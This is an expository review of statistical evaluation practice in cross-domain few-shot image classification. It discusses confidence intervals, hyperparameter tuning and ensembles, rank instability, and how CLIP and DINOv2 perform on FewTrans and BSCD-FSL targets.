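FewTrans fixes its random seed, so every method gets the same tasks and scores can be paired by task. It reports one paired test, between fine-tuning all of a network's weights and LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. LoRA scored 0.85 points higher on average. FewTrans also reports Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the spread of the differences. Together, the two figures imply a spread of about 4 points, as in the worked example.

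The test found no significant difference on six of the ten datasets, but its p-values don't match the stated 600 tasks per dataset. On Aircraft, the effect size d is 0.10 and p is 0.49, which would correspond to about 50 tasks. With 600 tasks and the same effect sizes, five of those six differences would be significant at the 5% level, though still small, between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Enough tasks can make any difference significant, so a reader also has to decide whether a gain of half a point is worth having.

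### What the interval leaves out

The formula treats the tasks as independent, but 600 tasks from a small dataset reuse the same images. The test classes of Textures contain 840 images, and a 5-way 5-shot task with 15 queries per class uses 100 of them, so each image appears in about 71 of the 600 tasks. The interval therefore estimates how much the mean would change with another 600 tasks from the same 840 images. The mean could change much more with 840 new photographs of the same textures.

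Lafargue and colleagues call the usual interval *closed* and one that allows for new images *open*. They estimated open intervals by drawing tasks until the dataset ran out, without using any image twice. The table shows the results for CLIP's image features with a linear classifier.

| Dataset | Test images | Images reused across 600 tasks | No image used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.6% ± 0.5 | 84.0% ± 4.5 |
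| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8% ± 0.9 | 69.9% ± 5.6 |
| Birds | 1,770 | 96.9% ± 0.3 | 97.2% ± 1.9 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 83.0% ± 0.9 | 77.0% ± 0.9 |
| Quick Draw | 7,710,295 | 75.8% ± 0.7 | 75.5% ± 0.4 |

Textures has enough images for only eight separate tasks, so its open interval is wide, at ±4.5. Quick Draw has enough for far more than 600, so its open interval is narrower than its closed one. Across all the datasets and methods tested, open intervals are on average about four times as wide as closed ones. The paper's text gives a ratio of 3.8 in the opposite direction, which contradicts its table.

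Even the open interval omits some sources of variation. Textures has seven test classes, so any two 5-way tasks share at least three of them, and the interval is a poor guide to how a method would do on seven other textures. Every score also comes from a single trained network. Retraining it from a different random start would change the features, and adding test tasks doesn't measure how much.

Paired tests recover much of the lost precision. Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between pairs of methods on nine datasets. When no image was used twice, 57 comparisons were conclusive with separate confidence intervals and 94 with paired tests. Of the 114 comparisons that looked conclusive when tasks reused images, 12 were inconclusive under the paired test.

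One comparison reversed on Traffic Signs, where fine-tuned DINO features beat CLIP features with class averages when tasks reused images but lost to them in the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can win on a dataset and lose on the distribution it was drawn from. A change in the mix of classes is a likelier explanation. Some classes in Traffic Signs are much larger than others, and when no image can appear twice, the small classes run out first, so later tasks contain only the large ones. This would also explain why CLIP's score on the dataset fell by six points, far more than either confidence interval can account for.

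Traffic Signs also violates the assumption that unused images are new evidence. Its 39,252 test images show only about 1,300 physical signs, with 30 frames of each, so the open interval of ±0.9 is probably too narrow.

Using fewer query images per task can narrow an open interval, because it leaves enough images for more tasks. With very few queries, though, each task's score becomes noisy. If Q is the number of queries per class, the variance of the mean is proportional to

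αQ + β/Q + γ

where α, β and γ depend on the data and the method. When α is positive, the best choice is Q = √(β/α). In Lafargue and colleagues' experiments this came to about 1 query per class for 1-shot tasks, 5 for 5-shot and 7 for 10-shot, well below the usual 15. Choosing Q this way raised the number of settled comparisons only from 94 to 97, so pairing matters much more.

### Tuning with labels that a user would not have

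Confidence intervals also assume that the method's settings are given. Triantafillou and colleagues discovered how much this can hide when they raised one learning rate in MAML, the one for adapting to the support set, from 0.01 to about 0.1. These are the scores after training on ImageNet alone:

| Dataset | Rate 0.01 | Rate about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36.1% ± 1.0 | 45.5% ± 1.1 |
| Aircraft | 34.5% ± 0.9 | 56.2% ± 1.1 |
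| Traffic Signs | 33.2% ± 1.3 | 50.9% ± 1.5 |
| MSCOCO | 27.5% ± 1.1 | 35.3% ± 1.2 |

Scores on all ten datasets rose by 8 to 22 points, many times the width of the intervals. With the lower rate, MAML did slightly worse on Aircraft than on ImageNet, which a reader could have attributed to domain shift, but with the higher rate it did almost 11 points better on Aircraft than on ImageNet.

Many researchers choose their settings using labelled images from the target dataset. The FewTrans paper calls this the "validation set illusion", since a real few-shot user has no such labels. Some researchers go further and tune on the test images. *LAMP* (2026), a method for adapting CLIP without training, uses ImageNet's 50,000 official validation images both to choose its settings and to compute its score, following the released code of two earlier methods. Its confidence intervals treat the chosen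 settings as fixed, so they leave out the effect of choosing them.

A fair alternative is to choose the settings on a separate dataset and use them for every target. But in 1-shot tests, the small DINOv2 model's best training length differed between UCF-101 and Plant Disease, and its best learning rates varied across datasets and tasks.

| Setting | Best value in ten EuroSAT tasks | Best average value on six datasets |
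|---|---|---|
| Passes through the support set | 15 to 40 | 10 to 50 |
| Learning rate, feature extractor | 0.000002 to 0.00005 | 0.000001 to 0.00002 |
| Learning rate, last layer | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.0005 to 0.01 |

The variation among the ten EuroSAT tasks probably overstates how much the best value depends on the task. The best value for a single task is the one that scored highest on its own query images, so when several settings score nearly the same, which one comes out best is a matter of chance. The differences among the six datasets are stronger evidence, because each best value is an average over several tasks. On one EuroSAT task, accuracy also ranged from about 20% to over 60% across the settings tried, so a poor choice can greatly reduce accuracy.

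Cross-validation needs no extra labels because it holds back part of the support set and tests each setting on it. This is impossible with only one example per class. With five examples per class, five-fold cross-validation trains on four and tests on one in each fold, and the best settings for four may not suit five. In the FewTrans experiments, settings chosen this way did worse than those that were best on average for the dataset, especially when there were few examples per class.

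This objection is weaker for methods with only one setting to choose. Many ways of adapting CLIP classify with a mixture of each class's average image features and the features of its name, and a single ratio controls the mixture. In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set that ratio by leaving out one support image at a time. Over ten datasets and five pre-trained models, this scored within 0.9 points of what the best ratio for the test set achieved. A single ratio on frozen features is much easier to estimate than two learning rates and a training length for a whole network.

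They also found that two linear classifiers that need no validation data beat the mixture by 1.9 and 1.5 points, even when the mixture used the best ratio for the test set. The intervals for these leads, computed by resampling related results in groups, run from 0.9 to 3.0 and from 0.3 to 2.6 points. The intervals are wide even though the averages include thousands of results, because results from the same group resemble each other.

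Other researchers have tried substitute data for validation. *Project and Mix* (2026) tested existing CLIP methods on 14 datasets using settings chosen on ImageNet. Their performance varied from one dataset to the next, much as one would expect from the FewTrans evidence. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) instead validates on retrieved images or on images of the same classes from another distribution. For ImageNet classes, validating on any of four shifted versions of ImageNet gave better stopping points than having no validation set. This approach requires other images of the target classes, which are easy to find for dogs but hard to find for rare skin lesions.

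### Averaging over a grid of settings

The averaging that FewTrans uses in place of a single best setting, a *hyperparameter ensemble*, works as follows:

1. Find the settings with the best average accuracy on a held-out dataset, one that is neither the source nor the target.
2. Build a grid around them. Each learning rate appears at its best value, five times that value and a fifth of it. For the training length, add 10 passes to the best value, then also use one-third and two-thirds of the result. A best value of 20 passes gives 10, 20 and 30.
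3. For each point on the grid, adapt a fresh copy of the pre-trained model to the task's support set.
4. Give each query image to all the adapted copies and average their scores for each class.
5. Answer with the class that has the highest average.

Suppose three copies give classes A and B the scores (2.0, 1.0), (1.5, 1.2) and (0.1, 0.4). The third copy scores B higher, but the averages are 1.2 for A and 0.87 for B, so the ensemble predicts A. Because the scores are raw, one badly tuned copy can outweigh the rest. If the third copy had given (0, 5), the ensemble would have predicted B.

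The builders of FewTrans tested the idea on 50 one-shot tasks from each of two datasets, with nine combinations of learning rates.

| Choice of settings | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the nine | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| Average of the nine | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Best of the nine | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| Ensemble over learning rates | 70.2% | 63.4% |
| Ensemble over learning rates and training length | 70.7% | 63.3% |

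On EuroSAT, the ensemble nearly matched the best of the nine single settings, even though three of them scored below 46%. On Aircraft, it beat all nine. The scores also changed little when the learning rates on the grid were three, five or ten times apart.

The builders also claim that the ensemble penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings, as it should if users can't tune them. They measured the penalty as the gap between the best single setting and the ensemble. Its correlation with sensitivity was 0.38, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the penalty. On EuroSAT, accuracy varied by 28 points across the settings, but the ensemble scored less than one point below the best setting. A sensitive method can therefore look nearly as good as a stable one.

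The description of the grid is inconsistent. The main text gives the same 3 × 3 grid of nine settings for every method, but the implementation details give a 3 × 3 × 3 grid of 27 for vision-only models and a 5 × 3 grid of 15 for models with a single learning rate. On EuroSAT and Aircraft, the choice between the two ensembles changed the score by only 0.5 and 0.1 points, but the larger one takes three times as much compute. Researchers comparing a new method with the published scores need to know which grid produced them.

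The ensemble still relies on the held-out dataset to place the grid. The best learning rate for the feature extractor varied by a factor of 20 across the six datasets, and the grid spans a factor of 25, so a grid centred near one end of the range would miss the best value at the other end. The published score comes from 9 to 27 adapted networks, so it isn't comparable with a score from one fine-tuned network, and reaching that accuracy requires running all of them.

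### Average rank and the choice of datasets

A single dataset with large gaps between methods can determine which method has the best average accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore rank the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and average the ranks. Methods share a rank when a test at the 95% confidence level finds no significant difference between them, so two methods tied for first each get 1.5.

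The average rank ignores how large a lead is. With ImageNet as the only source, fine-tuning's wide leads over Prototypical Networks on Traffic Signs and Aircraft count no more than narrow ones would. Fine-tuning has the higher mean accuracy over Meta-Dataset's ten datasets but the worse average rank. Leaving out a single dataset changes the order:

| Datasets counted | Fine-tuning, rank | Prototypical Networks, rank | Fine-tuning, accuracy | Prototypical Networks, accuracy |
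|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.90 | 2.65 | 57.0% | 56.1% |
| Without Birds | 2.67 | 2.78 | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Without ImageNet | 2.78 | 2.78 | 58.2% | 56.7% |

Fine-tuning ranks ahead on the nine datasets other than Birds, but adding Birds reverses the ranking. Leaving out ImageNet is the more natural choice for a study of domain shift, because it is the source these models trained on. Without ImageNet, the two methods tie exactly on the remaining nine datasets.

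Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table. If someone added a method that fell between these two on Aircraft, Textures and Traffic Signs and below both elsewhere, the average rank of Prototypical Networks would drop to 2.95 and fine-tuning would lead, with no change in either method's accuracy. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) documents a real case among time series classifiers, where swapping one weaker competitor for another reversed the order of two leading methods and made the difference between them statistically significant.

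Larger studies in other fields suggest that ten datasets are too few for a stable ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Across these 70 sets, six different models came first. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) ranked 13 methods on hundreds of random groups drawn from 18 datasets, and the most extreme rankings came from groups with only a few datasets. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) estimates that seven algorithms for spotting unusual data need about 200 datasets for reasonably stable ranks. It also found that tuning and the number of datasets affected the stability of the ranks much more than random seeds did.

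*Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that a significant difference on the given datasets need not carry over to a future one, so a test across tasks cannot replace testing on more datasets. In FewTrans's published averages for CLIP's image encoder, full fine-tuning scores 81.0% and the task-specific adapters of Li, Liu and Bilen score 82.3%, both with an interval of ±1.0. That is the typical interval for one dataset, and the average over 6,000 tasks has an interval of only about ±0.3. The FewTrans paper treats the overlapping ±1.0 intervals as a sign that the methods perform alike, but the lead of 1.3 points is real for these ten datasets, though it might not hold on others.

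The adapters' lead is less certain to hold on other datasets. It ranges from −0.6 points on Quick Draw to 5.6 on Fungi. If we treat the ten datasets as a sample of possible targets, the average lead is 1.3 points, with an interval of ±1.3 that reaches almost to zero. Without Fungi, the average lead is 0.8 points.

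## Testing models pre-trained on web-scale collections

CLIP was trained on 400 million web images paired with text, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabeled images. Experiments isolate domain shift by changing the training source while keeping the test tasks the same, which is expensive with collections this large. Outsiders also cannot list what CLIP's training data contains, because its developer, OpenAI, has never released the images.

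### What counts as the source

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Training pulls the features of each image towards the features of its own text and away from those of other texts. To classify, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a forest", and the text encoder turns it into features tₖ. An image x then belongs to class k with probability

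p(k | x) = exp(100 · cos(f(x), tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · cos(f(x), tⱼ))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features. The text features do the job that class averages do in Prototypical Networks, so CLIP can classify without any labelled images, which researchers call zero-shot classification. If an image has a cosine of 0.25 with "forest" and 0.22 with "river", the probability of forest is 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95. Because differences this small decide the answer, a badly represented class name can easily change it.

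Papers that adapt CLIP differ in what they treat as its source domain. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) uses miniImageNet and ranks the four BSCD-FSL targets by their dissimilarity to it, as Guo and colleagues did for networks trained on miniImageNet. *Improving CLIP Adaptation by Breaking Tail Alignment* (2026) treats natural images in general as the source. Yi, Zou and colleagues (2026) assume in *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* that the source dataset resembles CLIP's training images, so they test CLIP on that dataset without adapting it.

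CLIP trained on images from the web, which holds satellite maps, X-rays and photographs of diseased leaves, so it has probably seen some images of the kind in every BSCD-FSL target. The condition that source and target share no classes is almost certainly violated too, at least for classes such as forest and river. The shift from CLIP's source to satellite images therefore depends on how rare such images were in its training data.

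In source-free cross-domain few-shot learning, a method receives a pre-trained model and a task's support set, but no source images. *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026), a typical example, uses no source dataset and tunes its models directly on the target. A hospital that downloads a model and has a few labelled scans is in the same position. Because researchers can't vary the source in this setting, a source-free score measures how well a model and a method work on a target, but not how much the domain shift reduced performance.

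### 2026 results on the BSCD-FSL targets

Most source-free papers use five classes per task and the same version of CLIP, whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Their usual baseline is CLIP-LoRA, which adapts CLIP by adding small matrices. Yi and colleagues found that this adaptation makes CLIP focus on image patches that resemble all five class names at once. These patches carry information about the kind of image but little about which class it shows.

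The TIR method selects the 30% of patches most similar to each class name and counts the number of classes, S, for which each patch was selected. It then multiplies the features of every selected patch by 1 − 0.5 · (S − 3). A patch selected for all five classes gets a weight of 0, and one selected for a single class gets a weight of 2.

The table lists their results next to the fine-tuning scores of Guo and colleagues and the reference scores of Oh and colleagues, all with five examples per class.

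| Target | miniImageNet network, fine-tuned (2019) | CLIP-LoRA | CLIP-LoRA with TIR (2026) | Trained on 20% of the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 89.3% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| EuroSAT | 79.1% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| ISIC | 48.1% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| ChestX | 26.0% | 24.1% | 26.1% | 39.2% |

Accuracy on ChestX stayed the same when the source data grew from 38,400 photographs to 400 million images with text. Other methods did slightly better. Yi and colleagues list ReCIT, which adapts a smaller self-supervised model and also trains on source data, at 28.9%. The 13-point gap between TIR and the reference network shows that models can learn something from labelled X-rays that they did not learn from web images.

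Results on ISIC have changed more. After subtracting the 20% expected from guessing, the ImageNet network that Oh and colleagues tested reached 68% of the reference network's score, and CLIP with TIR reaches 103%. Comparison with this reference network can therefore no longer reveal a loss from domain shift on ISIC. CLIP may still have more to gain from skin images, because the reference network learned from only about 2,000 of them and a better-trained one might score well above 56%.

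CLIP's scores can depend on its image encoder as well as its source data. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applied CLIP-LoRA to two versions of CLIP with one example per class. The vision transformer scored 81.5% on EuroSAT and 85.1% on CropDiseases, while a ResNet-50, an older 50-layer design, scored 57.8% and 65.2%. On ChestX, the two versions scored 21.7% and 21.8%. OpenAI trained both on the same collection, so the distance between source and target data cannot explain the 24-point difference on EuroSAT's satellite images.

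The newest results, from November 2026, also use one example per class. *Intervene or Trust CLIP?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CoGA and reports how often unadapted CLIP classifies the support images correctly.

| Target | Unadapted CLIP on support images | CLIP-LoRA | TIR | CoGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 62% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| EuroSAT | 62% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
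| ISIC | 30% | 35.2% | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| ChestX | 21% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 22.7% |

CoGA averages 59.6% accuracy over the four targets, but it scores 65 points higher on CropDiseases than on ChestX. It improved on CLIP-LoRA by 7.3 points on ISIC and by 0.9 on ChestX, where it is still less than 3 points above random guessing.

Small differences between methods also need care here. In the table, TIR looks harmful on CropDiseases because it trails CLIP-LoRA by 1.6 points. The TIR score comes from a rerun by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, but the CLIP-LoRA score is identical to the one Yi and colleagues published. They reported a TIR score of 86.9%, which is 1.6 points above CLIP-LoRA. Mixing reruns with copied baselines can therefore change whether a method appears to help or hurt.

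### How far to trust CLIP's own answer

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the right way to adapt CLIP depends on how well it already recognises the target. Their reasoning uses a simple model of a classifier that blends two estimates of what a class looks like. One is the average of K support images, whose expected squared error is v = dσ²/K, where d is the number of features and σ² is the variance of each. The other is CLIP's text features for the class, which lie at a distance δ from the true average. If the text gets a weight γ, the expected squared error is

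R(γ) = (1 − γ)² · v + γ² · δ²

which is smallest at γ = v / (v + δ²). Suppose dσ² is 10 and δ² is 5. With one example per class v is 10, and CLIP's text deserves two-thirds of the weight. With five examples v falls to 2, and it deserves 2/7. If CLIP is far off, with δ² at 40, the text deserves only a fifth of the weight even with one example.

Because δ is not directly observable, CoGA uses unadapted CLIP's performance on the support images as a proxy. If CLIP classifies fewer than half of them correctly and on average scores a wrong class above the correct one, CoGA reweights the image patches much as TIR does and doubles the learning rate. Otherwise, it adapts CLIP without reweighting and averages the adapted model's prediction with unadapted CLIP's.

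To test the rule, Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran both versions on 200 tasks from each target. With one example per class, the version with reweighting scored 0.72 points higher on tasks where CLIP got fewer than half of the support images right, and 1.31 points lower on the rest. With five examples, the loss on the easier tasks disappeared, as the model predicts. The two versions also differ in learning rate and averaging, so these differences can't be attributed to reweighting alone. TIR showed the same pattern against CLIP-LoRA on matched tasks, scoring 0.78 points higher where CLIP got fewer than half of the support images right and 1.92 points lower where it got more than half right.

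### FewTrans's comparison of pre-trained models

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* compares ten pre-trained models on FewTrans. Each task has 2 to 15 classes (except on ImageNet-Sketch) and at most 10 labelled images per class. The paper adapts every model the same way, by fine-tuning all its weights with an ensemble over settings.

| Model | Training data | Flowers | EuroSAT | Fungi | Plant Disease | Aircraft | Average of ten |
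|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 84.1% | 84.1% | 47.6% | 72.5% | 51.7% | 68.9% |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 92.1% | 88.1% | 62.1% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 77.4% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-1K | 90.8% | 86.4% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 55.7% | 77.9% |
| iBOT | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 93.6% | 89.1% | 60.8% | 86.3% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| BiT, 101 layers | ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 99.6% | 87.0% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 57.5% | 79.5% |
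| CLIP | 400 million images with text | 96.9% | 88.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 78.8% | 82.7% |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million images, no labels | 99.6% | 87.0% | 69.9% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 82.8% |
| DINOv2, base | 142 million images, no labels | 99.9% | 87.7% | 74.9% | 91.8% | 70.3% | 85.3% |

Apart from ResNet-50, the models pre-trained on ImageNet-1K all average between 77.4% and 78.0%, with or without labels. The FewTrans paper concludes that the size of the training collection drives the improvement. Size is only part of the explanation, since the small DINOv2 matched CLIP with about a third as many images, and the models also differ in training method and in the content of their training collections.

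EuroSAT is the exception to the trend. iBOT, pre-trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, scores highest there, 1.4 points above DINOv2-base. A larger web collection helped with mushrooms and aircraft, which people photograph and post online, but not with satellite images at this number of examples.

The choice of adaptation method mattered much less than the choice of model. Of nine ways of adapting CLIP's image encoder, eight averaged between 81.0% and 82.3%, and the ninth, fitting only a new last layer, averaged 77.2%. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2-base raised the average more than switching between any two of those eight methods. A paper that introduces a new method and a newer model together therefore needs a baseline that uses the same model.

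### Rare class names

CLIP beats DINOv2-base on six of the ten datasets but trails it by 20 points on Fungi and 15 on Plant Disease. The FewTrans paper attributes these deficits to the class names. Fungi uses scientific names such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, and Plant Disease combines familiar words into unfamiliar phrases such as "cedar apple rust leaf". Both kinds of name were rare in the text encoder's training data, so CLIP's text features for these classes are poor starting points.

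Class names that are rare in CLIP's training data create a shift in language. Even if the images resemble those in the training data and a botanist might find the classes easy, CLIP still has to match the images to those names. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so this shift does not affect it.

Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder alone, with an ordinary last layer in place of the class names, shows how much the names explain.

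| Model | Quick Draw | Fungi | Plant Disease | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, names only, no adaptation | 57.4% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 69.2% |
| CLIP, both encoders fine-tuned | 76.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| CLIP, only the text encoder fine-tuned | 75.8% | 62.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| CLIP, image encoder without names | 78.9% | 58.9% | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K | 75.1% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 55.7% |
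| DINOv2, base | 79.6% | 74.9% | 91.8% | 70.3% |

Dropping the names raised CLIP's accuracy by 4.1 points on Fungi and 6.5 on Plant Disease. This closed about a fifth of its gap to DINOv2-base on Fungi and a little under half on Plant Disease, so most of the gap comes from the image features. Without names, CLIP scores slightly below ConvNeXt on both datasets, even though ConvNeXt was trained on only 1.3 million photographs. Language may still be indirectly responsible. Web text seldom gives a mushroom's species, so CLIP's image encoder had little training signal for telling two brown mushrooms apart.

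The Aircraft results also weaken the rare-word explanation. The FewTrans paper lists codes such as "A340-600" among the difficult names, yet CLIP scores 69.2% on Aircraft from the names alone. Using the names adds 8 points to its image encoder's score, which accounts for all of CLIP's lead over DINOv2-base. Such codes are rare in ordinary English but probably common alongside photographs of aircraft. The reverse happens on Quick Draw, where the classes have everyday names but CLIP does 2.4 points better without them.

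The paper's statistical evidence has the same limitation. The paper scores each dataset's class names by how often their words appear in general use, and finds a rank correlation of −0.88 between that frequency and the gain from adapting CLIP. The reported p-value of 0.0039 fits a sample of eight datasets, not ten. Some gains also go against the trend. Fine-tuning both encoders raised accuracy by 24 points on EuroSAT, whose classes have names like "river" and "forest", and by 16 points on Fungi.

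A cleaner test changes only the text given to the model. In *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026) ran CLIP twice on each task from the BSCD-FSL targets, with the same classes, support images and queries. One run used a plain template with the class name, and the other used a written description of what the class looks like.

Before adaptation, the descriptions raised accuracy on EuroSAT and CropDisease by 8 to 22 points. After LoRA had adapted the image encoder to the support set, the advantage shrank to between 0.7 and 3 points. The wording had greatly reduced unadapted CLIP's accuracy on these two targets, and adapting to one or five labelled images per class recovered most of the loss. On ISIC and ChestX, the descriptions helped only after adaptation, and only slightly on ChestX with one example.

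A control with descriptions assigned to the wrong classes confirmed that the effect depends on matching each description to its class, not on the text being longer.

FewTrans gives further evidence about which names CLIP can learn by testing it on classes it has seen by name only. Fine-tuning both encoders on some of a dataset's classes raised accuracy on other classes from 59.2% to 68.9% for Plant Disease but only from 39.3% to 39.6% for Fungi. Plant Disease names share words, so learning what "rust" looks like on one plant may help with another, whereas each Latin species name in Fungi has to be learned separately.

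### Exposure to the target

DINOv2-base scores 99.9% on Flowers, which leaves almost no room for a better method to improve. FewTrans removed Oxford Pets and Food101 because scores on them were close to the maximum, and by that rule it should remove Flowers too.

DINOv2's training images make the score harder to interpret. The FewTrans paper describes the 142 million images as curated, so they are not a random sample of the web. If the curation favoured photographs resembling the benchmark datasets, the Flowers test would fall somewhere between in-domain and out-of-domain.

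BiT reached 99.6% on Flowers after training on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with many more plant categories. This suggests that ordinary exposure to many kinds of flower is enough for a near-perfect score. Whether or not such exposure explains DINOv2's 99.9%, that score is weak evidence of how well the model handles an unfamiliar domain.

The direct way to settle such questions is an experiment like the earlier one with JFT, where removing aircraft and bird images from training lowered scores on those targets by 13 to 14 points. For DINOv2, this would mean retraining the model without flower images.

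### Tiers of shift based on zero-shot accuracy

*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* introduced a benchmark in 2025 for models like CLIP. According to the paper, many datasets in the standard CLIP tests overlap heavily with the kinds of image CLIP trained on. The benchmark therefore uses seven datasets from more specialised fields, sorted into three tiers of domain shift by CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Each test uses all of a dataset's classes. The last two columns give the results of the paper's own method on CLIP's vision transformer, averaged over three runs.

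| Dataset | Tier of shift | Classes | Zero-shot accuracy | Multiple of guessing | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes | Low | 45 | 60.3% | 27 | 75.0% | 90.1% |
| Crop pests | Medium | 102 | 13.0% | 13 | 20.9% | 45.8% |
| Skin diseases | Medium | 40 | 18.2% | 7 | 34.4% | 68.9% |
| Tissue samples | High | 12 | 17.8% | 2.1 | 33.8% | 68.3% |
| Retina scans | High | 12 | 11.0% | 1.3 | 27.6% | 59.6% |
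| Steel defects | High | 6 | 17.2% | 1.0 | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| Galaxies | High | 10 | 9.1% | 0.9 | 34.1% | 60.8% |

Raw accuracy does not produce these tiers, because CLIP scores lower on the crop pests, in the medium tier, than on the tissue samples in the high one. Accuracy relative to guessing does, and it is the better choice when the number of classes runs from 6 to 102. (The paper gives 12 classes for the retina scans in one place and 15 in another, which doesn't affect their tier.)

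The high-shift tier groups together datasets that seem to be hard for CLIP for different reasons. The steel-defect dataset is in this tier because CLIP does no better than guessing from names such as "crazing" and "rolled-in scale". But one labelled image of each defect raises accuracy from 17% to 87%, so CLIP's image features must already have separated most of the defects without being linked to those names. On the galaxy dataset, in the same tier, CLIP also starts at about the level of guessing, but it reaches only 34% with one labelled image per class and 61% with sixteen, so the features themselves seem to be the problem.

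Zero-shot accuracy is therefore a poor measure of distance, because it compares the target's images with the target's class names and uses no source images. It measures how well CLIP can already name the classes, which depends on the images, how fine the distinctions are and how the class names are worded. It doesn't measure difficulty in the sense of Oh and colleagues, since a network trained on steel defects would probably classify them easily. Liu, Deng and Shao raised zero-shot accuracy on some targets by more than 8 points by describing the classes better, without changing the images, so a dataset near the boundary between two tiers of "domain shift" could move to the lower one if somebody rewrote its labels.

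Unadapted CLIP's accuracy is still useful for choosing how to adapt the model. Across nine target datasets, Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that TIR with one example per class tended to help more where unadapted CLIP was less accurate on the support images (a correlation of −0.86). A benchmark would measure domain shift better if it fixed the number of classes, left out their names and compared CLIP's image encoder with a network trained on other images from the target dataset. On the steel defects, that comparison would probably show only a small loss in accuracy.
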